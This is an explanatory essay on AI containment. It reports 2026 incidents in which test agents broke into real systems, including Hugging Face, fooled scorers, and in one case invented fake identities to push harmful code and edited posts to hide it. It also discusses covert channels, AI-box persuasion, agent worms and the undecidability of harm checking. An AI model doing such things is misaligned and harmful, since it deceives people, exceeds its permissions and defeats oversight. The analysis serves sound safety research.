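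The incident bears on Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of cooperating AIs. Many agents helped one another with problems, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone. But the agents had conflicts, and by July 13 they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

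The cooperation depended on OpenAI's computers. On July 12 many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators that METR had identified, and the attack faded. METR could not establish why the runs ended. But earlier agents had left key material and code in the store, and on July 19 agents running on a different model found them and used them to become administrators again.

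Outsiders can check only part of this account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say the report marks any important removals. They did not examine how far the security breach went, or whether the agents under investigation would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

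### The organisations that Claude entered

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

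The fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The second organisation affected was the security company that installed Mythos 5's package. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and entered one company's application.

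The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three cases by the next day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on July 27. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything, but PyPI's own security systems had automatically removed the harmful package.

Compared with the attack on Hugging Face, these cases are weaker evidence that AI systems take access that people withhold. The models did not break out of anything, and they mostly acted on a false belief that their developer had given them. They also used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

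The false belief doesn't excuse everything the models did. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 came to recognise that the company was real and continued the attack anyway. Mythos 5 noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It was also the newest of the three models, but Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three isolated incidents.

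Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate covers many kinds of tests, so it is a poor guide to how often a model would attack a real company that it had found and could easily reach.

### Fake identities in a British test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the agents had internet access from the start. Across 122 runs, the institute had seven models try to break into two simulated networks. It left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

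In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, then invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code. It reasoned that a reply from one of these accounts would be more believable if it waited a few minutes, according to Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people.

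The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

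The agents did not break out of the sandbox or try to. Nobody had specifically told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI notes that in other runs an agent went outside the test even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, about 21% of the 43 runs with that model. That figure would be a misleading estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Mint reports that one of these agents proposed rules for sharing a GitHub account, and that the arrangement worked until one agent locked the other out.

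### Ordinary tasks

Hacking tests are an unusual source of evidence, because the developer has asked the model to break into something. OpenAI's records also include more routine assignments. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open. It tried and failed to get onto the internet through the software store. Another agent lacked a file of protein data and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it.

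A third agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had more permissions than it should have, used them to gain full control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for this during training.

These cases support the claim that systems look for extra access in pursuit of ordinary goals, but the reason may differ from the one Omohundro and Bostrom gave. They expected a capable agent to seek resources because it would see how useful they were. OpenAI's agents may instead have been following a habit that training had strengthened. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. If habit is the main cause, different training might remove much of the behaviour. An agent that worked out the value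 of extra access afresh for each task would be harder to correct.

An incident in China comes closest to a system acquiring money. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays a report by a team linked to the technology company Alibaba. During training, the team's agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and its traffic also looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. No prompt contained instructions to do either. The team discovered the activity through security alerts and at first took it for an ordinary break-in. The account is second-hand, and there is no indication that the agent could have spent anything it earned.

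In August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test, again after an error by Irregular. The same month, a security firm said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a sandbox made with AISI's free software. AISI replied that the software had worked but the firm had set it up badly, according to Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet*. In September, OpenAI reported that agents had entered Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks.

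### How much the incidents prove

Many commentators reject the idea that any AI "went rogue". A technology law scholar argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* that software will pursue every available option if nobody specifies its limits, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* calls it "spectacularly negligent" to let agents with hacking tools run unwatched for days. Hugging Face's investigators saw no malice. One of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

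Much of this is fair criticism of the companies, but it mostly fails as an objection to the claim about superintelligence, because that claim doesn't require malice or rebellion. A system that tries every option in pursuit of a fixed goal is exactly what believers in instrumental convergence worry about. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) uses a term that suits both sides, "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

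In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects that OpenAI's agents do not appear to have been under any restriction against entering outside servers, so they can hardly have defied one. This fits the British test quite well and Anthropic's to some extent, but it doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had blocked internet access, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their own reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Of 533 agents already on the message board, over 90% joined.

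The behavior of OpenAI's agents is better evidence than the circuit that turned into a radio in 2002, because the agents got past barriers that people had deliberately set up. They also obtained credentials, outside computers and one another's help. The modest version of premise 3, that a capable system can gain some means that nobody gave it, no longer depends on thought experiments.

A stronger version of the claim has much less support. Some of the credentials were publicly visible, and several of the companies had weak defences. The missing safeguards also matter, because OpenAI found in early tests that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But such instructions mainly affect what a model tries to do, so they give no reason to think it would fail if it tried.

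The agents were also conspicuous. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 of their actions, and Hindustan Times quotes Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos as saying of AI as an attacker, "Stealthy it is not". Conspicuous activity only helps defenders who are monitoring for it, however, and two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing for days or months.

No AI system is known to have kept access it took for long. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model. The agents had no reason to prepare for these responses, because their goal was a good score on a test that would soon end. Their failure to keep access is therefore weak evidence that a system with a long-term goal would fail too. Their success at breaking in is also weak evidence that such a system would achieve its goal, because it would have to survive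 the response to the break-in.

The incidents also fit the earlier finding that AI's advantage is clearest in technical work. The agents did well against computers but badly when they needed a person to agree. Mythos 5 could not get the money for a phone number, and the supporters it invented failed to persuade one volunteer. These are only two failures, and the model was improvising both times. AISI credits human vigilance for the second failure and says that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

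## Isolating the system from the world

In the 2026 tests, OpenAI left its agents access to a software store and AISI left its agents access to the internet, because agents need such things to do their work. Isolation, or boxing, is stricter and leaves a system only a few channels, which people monitor. Many who think a superintelligent system could gain the means to act on any goal also think that even isolation would fail to contain it.

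### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists took up the problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Suppose a firm gives its accounts to a tax program that another company wrote. The program may calculate the tax correctly but also send the accounts to the company that owns it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent such a program from sending information to anyone but its caller, in this case the firm. He pointed out that a leak is usually harder for the customer to detect than a wrong answer, because it leaves no evidence.

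Lampson sorted possible leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are places where the program can write something for its owner to read later, such as a file. Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill. If the bill can be any amount from $100.00 to $110.23, it has 1,024 possible values, enough to encode the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the firm.

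A covert channel is something that can carry information even though nobody meant it to. For example, a program can alternate between heavy work and idling, and another program on the same computer can read the pattern from how slowly its own work runs. Lampson noted that, with a suitable code, any slowdown, however slight, would be enough to get the message through. An AI that controlled its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code, according to IAI's *The AI containment problem*.

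The simplest safeguard is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. He also wanted the customer to decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program to a set pace. If this was too burdensome, the customer could accept a limit on how much information leaks. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

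The leaks Lampson described work only if someone outside knows the code. A lone AI would have no such partner at first, so nobody would read Morse code from its fan, although several copies in separate boxes could read one another's signals. A more serious difference is that Lampson's definition of confinement lets the program tell its caller anything, and the caller is the person a superintelligence could most easily influence. Even perfect confinement in his sense would therefore leave the most dangerous channel open.

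### A world with nothing leaking out or in

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity", in which developers would build AI inside a simulated world whose laws gave it no way out. They could watch how the systems behaved there and let them into the real world only if the systems seemed benign.

Chalmers saw that the simulation could not be literally leakproof, since watching it brings information out and affects the people watching. An AI that understood human psychology could behave in ways that made them want to release it. He therefore added that as little information as possible should leak in. He said developers should not talk to the system or tell it about people, and should remove any quirks suggesting that somebody had designed its world. Even then, he expected a superintelligence to get out if it wanted to. He thought the method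 was more promising for earlier, less capable systems, which people could study before loosening the restrictions step by step.

Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so even before anyone uses them, they fail the condition that no information about the outside world leaks in. An AI trained only inside a simulated world might be easier to contain, but it would know nothing about human diseases or law, so it would be much less useful.

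### Questions that people could answer themselves

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up Chalmers's problem. He thought long-term confinement was unlikely to work, but hoped a good protocol might delay the harm. His protocol permits only "safe questions". These are questions that people could eventually answer without the AI, and whose possible answers look equally likely beforehand.

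In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden message.

Asking the AI could slow the work if the AI is dishonest, although Yampolskiy held that it could only speed it up. If one of the two cures works, a scientist who chose between them at random would have it after three or six years, 4.5 on average. An honest AI would cut that to three years, and a hostile one that always named the wrong cure would raise it to six.

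The protection limits the harm from any one answer to what bad luck could cause. It doesn't extend to a long series of answers, because an AI that chose every one could bring about a combination that luck would almost never produce. People who had benefited from safe questions would also be tempted to ask slightly less safe ones.

### What a container has to do

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, looked for measures that developers might actually adopt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at about the human level or above. The paper focuses mainly on testing. Developers have to test a system to find out whether it is safe, but testing an unsafe system may itself be dangerous.

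In one thought experiment, an AGI's only goal is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in such games to run their own code on the console, and so to reach the largest score that fits in its memory, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. An AGI might do the same, realise that the computer recording its score could hold a bigger number, and look for a bug that would let it run code there too. From that computer it might discover the internet, and other games of Mario with low scores. It would not need to know at the start that an outside world existed.

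Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container that could hold such a system during tests.

| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | The system sends radio signals by varying its computations |
| Protect logs | Programmers who inspect the system see a false record |
| Provide reliable tripwires | The system removes a check that would have stopped it |
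| Make tests repeatable | Developers cannot reproduce odd behaviour to study it |
| Allow a full reset | The system alters the hardware and so affects later tests |
| Keep tests apart | Systems in different tests exchange information |

An air gap, meaning no physical connection to other networks, meets only part of the first requirement. It doesn't protect the logs, and developers may bridge it themselves to get around a technical problem. Babcock and colleagues proposed several layers of protection, with alarms in the outer layers, where the system would have trouble finding them. A system that broke through one layer would still face the next, and might set off an alarm in time for people to shut it down. Turchin (2021) likewise modelled AI confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, though he thought confinement useful only as an addition to other measures.

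Some of these measures have much greater drawbacks than others. Putting the computer's power switch within reach costs almost nothing. Allowing the system to answer only a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would also make it much less useful and harder to study. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) then offered guidelines for building sandboxes that could withstand information leaks, cyberattacks from inside and attempts to manipulate people. OpenAI's tests in 2026 failed at least the last two requirements in the table, because the software store let agents exchange messages and kept material that later agents used.

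### How much an answer can carry

A completely sealed-off AI would be harmless but useless, as MIRI's researchers pointed out. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they gave the same answer fifteen years ago, when sceptics suggested boxing. They add that an AI could misuse any channel through which it could help.

Information theory gives a rough measure of such a channel's capacity. If a system gives n answers, each with k possible values, it can choose among kⁿ different messages, and its answers carry n·log₂(k) bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry 20 bits, enough for about a million (2²⁰) different messages. At about ten bits per word, a 1,000-word answer carries roughly 10,000 bits, and the number of possible messages has about 3,000 digits. A ten-megabyte file containing a machine design can carry up to 80 million bits.

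The number of bits a system can send limits how many different messages it can choose from, but not how much harm one message could do. A single bit could be disastrous if the question was whether to launch a missile. Twenty yes-or-no answers could pick one of a million plans that people already had, though they could not describe a new machine.

Limiting the information in each answer also doesn't help much if people can ask as many questions as they like. A LessWrong commenter, spenser n, imagines a criminal who asks an AI for a harmful program one binary digit at a time. A one-megabyte program would take about eight million questions. At one question per second, this would take 93 days, but software that asked a thousand per second would need just over two hours.

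The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an AI that answers only yes-or-no questions and that people reset to keep it from building up a plan across many answers. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* concludes that such an AI might, in principle, get around these restrictions. It is unclear whether it could do so in practice, because it would have to give dishonest answers without anyone noticing.

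Tools for studying an AI also carry information out of it. *how do we align an agi without getting socially engineered* warns that each additional tool for looking inside a system, or researcher who talks to it, gives the system another way to manipulate people. That risk might outweigh the value of what the researchers learn.

### The argument about Alice

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. People hope the AI will tell her how to build technology that no human could invent. To build it, Alice would have to do many things she didn't fully understand, so the AI would in effect be acting through her.

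Alice could follow her instructions perfectly and still serve the AI's purposes, because her instructions are to build what it designs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking such a design to examining a machine built by aliens who had a strong reason to trick us. Their argument doesn't require Alice to be gullible. They think a sufficiently intelligent AI probably could manipulate even a very suspicious person, but say readers often mistake this for their main point.

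This assumes that whatever is too hard for people to invent is also too hard for them to check. Formal proofs are an exception. Each line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a short program can check a proof a million lines long that no human could have found. Developers could show people only the program's verdict, so that they never read anything the AI had written. Alice could then rely on the result without understanding the proof, though the program might contain a bug, or the statement being proved might not mean quite what people thought.

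It is harder to think of important problems that a proof would solve. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory, presents part of this dispute as a dialogue. One speaker says that a computer sealed in a chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link for sending answers, would be safe even if it turned against people. The other asks how useful such a computer would be. If people used it to write the code for an AI that acts in the world, it would be as useful as that AI, but no easier to build safely.

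A drug design is much harder to check. Chemists can confirm that a molecule has the structure the AI described, and doctors can test it on patients, but trials reveal only harms that are common enough and appear soon enough. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no injuries. Drugs designed by humans carry the same risk of accidental harm, but a hostile AI could deliberately choose a harm that the usual tests miss.

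Even so, a molecule of a few dozen atoms has much less room for a hidden function than a machine with thousands of parts, and regulators could insist on longer trials. Software falls in between. People can test a program and sometimes prove that it does what they specified, but no general test can detect every harmful program.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they conclude that people lose all the safety of the box as soon as they let the AI affect the world. The loss depends on how much of the AI's output people act on without being able to check it. But the argument is strong for new medicines and machines, which are among the main things people want from a superintelligence.

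### Pressure to open the box

Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that developers won't keep their systems isolated, because an AI that can read email and use the internet makes more money. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a change of this kind among the company's own staff. It says that a year earlier Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive because of it.

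The same trade-off affects much smaller decisions. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the company's programming agent, Codex, runs commands without network access by default. This stops the commands from uploading private files, but also from downloading software that many programming jobs need. Users can turn on network access, but each user who does so weakens the isolation a little.

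### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky also tried to show that one person guarding a text channel would not be enough. He wanted to test his claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", where a transhuman is a mind well beyond the human level. He played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper with the power to release it.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI player for two hours and wins by not releasing it in that time. The AI player may make threats within the story, but may not offer real bribes or threaten real harm. The release must be knowing and voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.

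In *shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky recalls an opponent who could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to persuade him. They played for $20 of the opponent's money, and Yudkowsky won, as he had in an earlier game for $10. He says he used no trick and did not offer to pay his opponent more than the stake.

Bloom and Multicore count five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, and report that both men won many but not all of their games. Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him, whereas Corwin found his own and set no time limit. Tuxedage reported two more wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and rewrote the rules to require gatekeepers to pay attention to what the AI player said.

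Yudkowsky has never published the text of his games, so nobody outside them can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. On an early discussion page, *AI in a box*, one person thought he had probably kept to the rules, but had a friend who doubted it. Even if he did keep to them, it would be alarming only if he won with an argument that would work on a real guard. A gatekeeper might instead have given in because a surprising result would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, which would not persuade someone guarding a real superintelligence.

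Many gatekeepers were confident that they would not give in, so their defeats suggest that such confidence is a poor guide. But the gatekeepers are an unusual group. People who volunteer for this game probably enjoy unusual arguments about AI, while a professional guard might refuse to discuss the matter at all. The volunteers also knew that no real AI would escape. The games therefore show that some people will release the "AI" under these rules, but not how often real guards would.

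In other respects the game was harder for the AI player than the real situation would be, because Yudkowsky had only human intelligence and a few hours. If a real system had a 1% chance of persuading its guard in each conversation, and the conversations were independent, it would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 conversations. Requiring two guards to agree would help, unless the same argument persuaded both. The 2026 fundraising experiment is better evidence of AI's persuasive ability, because it measured real donations, but its participants had not been ordered to refuse.

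### Whether sandboxes are enough

Security specialists disagree about what the failures of 2026 mean for sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder blames poor construction and says that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a more pessimistic assessment, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) could not contain a modern agent with hacking skills.

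Both could be right if most sandboxes are weak but people could build much better ones. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said his group had published a paper the year before on software and hardware that would make escapes harder. Some people had dismissed the work as a defence against science fiction.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026) that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another if they share any channel. Stronger sandboxes would not solve this problem. OpenAI's agents left instructions in the software store, and other agents changed what they were doing after reading them.

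Green, whom the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, explains that these are the two halves of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One half is a message that takes over the agent reading it, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. Personal assistants that read and write email, chat messages and shared documents could provide both. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread such messages, although nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

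Lampson's rule about calling other programs also implies that if a confined agent can send messages to an agent that people don't trust, they have to confine that agent too, and so on to every agent it can reach. The SC Media column *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* likewise argues that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. For an assistant with an email account, the boundary could include most of the agents in the world.

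To spread, Green's worm would still have to persuade enough agents to obey it. Suppose each agent it takes over sends the message to 50 others. If 1% of them obey, each infected agent infects 0.5 others on average and the worm dies out, but if 3% obey, each infects 1.5 and the worm spreads. Developers could stop it by training their agents to ignore instructions from strangers, without changing any sandboxes.

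## The proof that no general test for harm exists

People would have less need for sandboxes if they could tell, before running a program, whether it would hurt anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no procedure can do this for every program, and conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof is short and sound, but the conclusion is much broader than what they proved.

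### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds up a column of figures stops after the last one, while a program that searches for an odd number divisible by two never stops, because no such number exists. Running a program can show that it finishes but can't show that it never will, since it might still stop later. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and its input, whether it will ever finish. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

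To see why, suppose somebody has written a predictor that always gives an answer. A programmer can then write a program, Contrary, that runs the predictor on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the prediction is "finishes", Contrary loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. The predictor is wrong about Contrary either way, and the same trick works against any predictor. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the predictor to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author who looks up their own book and does the opposite will make the catalogue wrong, whatever it lists.

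### From finishing to harming

Suppose a procedure, Harm, could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues show that Harm would also solve the halting problem.

For any program T and input I, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I without letting T affect anything outside the computer, then carries out an instruction that harms people. If T never finishes, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes.

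Harm can be given HaltHarm's code without anyone running it. A "yes" would mean that T finishes, and a "no" would mean that T runs forever. Since this would work for every T and every I, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there are no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸. A short program could test each even number in turn, starting from 4, and open a safe if it ever found an exception. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to tell whether this program will ever open the safe. Pérez-Acle also points out that anyone who watches a program for long enough will catch it if it opens the safe, but no amount of watching can show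 that it never will.

The same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that if a question about a program's behaviour has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Questions about a program's text can be much easier. For example, a simple search can check whether the word "send" appears in the code, but no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever send anything.

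### How the proof applies to a superintelligence

So far the proof concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program on any input and would have some way to harm people, so it could run HaltHarm. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and the proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is.

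Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge something close to this. They note that people run billions of programs every day without proof that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that it won't. But they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able to do, not on the theorem.

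The paper also uses "containable" in an unusual sense, in which a control strategy must stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A computer sealed in a vault fails this test because the vault blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The theorem has no bearing on whether the vault would hold, because a vault doesn't need to predict harm. The objections to isolation are that it wastes the system's abilities and that people might let it out.

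The theorem rules out one method of control, a procedure that correctly determines whether any given program is harmful. Public statements of the result have claimed more. In a draft, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called strict containment "infeasible", which they changed to "impossible" in the published abstract. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

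### Checkers that refuse when in doubt

A checker can avoid the problem by refusing every program it can't show to be safe. Suppose a company's computers can send data out only through an instruction named SEND, and programs can't write new code for themselves. A checker that approves only programs without SEND in their code will always finish, because it only has to read the code, and will never approve a program that sends data out.

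But the SEND checker rejects many harmless programs. One might send only a postcode to fetch a weather forecast. Another might be written to send the company's secrets only if it finds an odd number divisible by two, which it never will. Computer scientists call such a checker sound, because it never approves a program that it should refuse, but incomplete, because it refuses some that it could safely approve.

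Pérez-Acle measured how often a similar rule rejects safe programs by trying it on every possible miniature program of a certain kind. The programs had to keep a secret out of what they published, and the rule approved only those that published nothing. Among programs that kept the secret, it approved 35.3% of those with three internal states but only 10.9% of those with five. More sophisticated checkers can do better, such as Linux's eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires the supplier of a program to include a proof that it is safe, so the checker only has to check the proof.

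No improvement will remove the incompleteness altogether. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a language model that could produce any text, and a rule that no procedure can apply correctly to every text. They prove that a guard that blocks everything the rule forbids must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Those texts might all be ones that nobody wants, however, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use.

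Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound checker can limit its errors to refusing harmless programs. Those refusals may mean losing useful programs, but they aren't dangerous in the way that approving a harmful program would be.

A more serious weakness is that the checker rules out only the specific thing it looks for. A program with no SEND instruction could still display bad medical advice, or leak data through one of Lampson's covert channels. "Never uses SEND" is a precise rule about code, but nobody has an equally precise rule for "never harms people".

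### The response from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in February 2021, a month after the paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem but objects to the conclusion, because the theorem concerns arbitrary programs and engineers want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

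CSER also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing which programs to carry out. Developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either.

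The reply about particular programs refutes the claim that the theorem makes safety impossible. It also answers later work such as *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from the halting problem and related theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. Proving that no single test works for every program doesn't prove that a given program is unpredictable.

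The suggestion that AI could avoid running arbitrary programs is less convincing as a practical plan, because today's agents routinely write and run new programs and would be much less useful if they couldn't. Developers could instead limit how long each program runs. If the limit is an hour, a checker can determine with certainty whether a program does some forbidden thing in that time by running it in a sandbox for an hour.

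### Programs written to defeat a checker

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both right about every time-limited program and much faster than running the program for the full time. The obstacle is a version of Contrary, a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. He wrote such a program against each of eight checkers. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right about it, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit he tried.

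Ordinary programs are much easier to test. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Running each for only 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed none.

Intelligence matters here, unlike in the original proof, because a superintelligence would be good at writing programs that exploit a particular checker's weaknesses. A checker's record on ordinary programs would therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do against these. However, the trick doesn't work against a sound checker. Suppose a program will open the safe only if the checker approves it. A sound checker never approves it, so the program never opens the safe. The program is therefore harmless, though the system still isn't allowed to run it.

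### Why large learned systems are hard to verify

CSER concedes that complex AI systems may have consequences that are hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. This practical difficulty is a better argument against relying on proofs than the theorem is. Alfonseca and colleagues make the argument themselves when they say that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. But a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would have to take in information about the whole world.

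Engineers have verified the core of an operating system, but they designed it to be verified and could state exactly what it should do. A language model's behavior, by contrast, depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet work out from those numbers what the model will do in every situation.

Melo and colleagues note that a typical neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input and therefore always finishes. The halting problem is thus not what makes such a network hard to test for harm. In principle, someone could test it on every possible input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so for a message of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the number of possible inputs has 302 digits. The tester would also need a way to judge whether each output was harmful. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence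 Alignment* (2024), adds that the network is no longer guaranteed to finish when an agent runs it in a loop, though limiting the number of rounds restores the guarantee.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify a finished system. This would avoid the theorem. But nobody has built a system comparable to today's leading models this way, and such a system might be much less capable.

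Individual proofs can take a lot of work, as the history of "busy beavers" shows. A busy beaver is a tiny idealised computer that does as much as possible before stopping. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, people believed that about 40 machines with five internal states would run forever but couldn't prove it. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) then settled whether each of the 181,385,789 five-state machines on their list stops, with a proof checked by software. The longest run that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. So people settled every case of this size without a general procedure. But this was the first new busy beaver value in more than 40 years, and one machine with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

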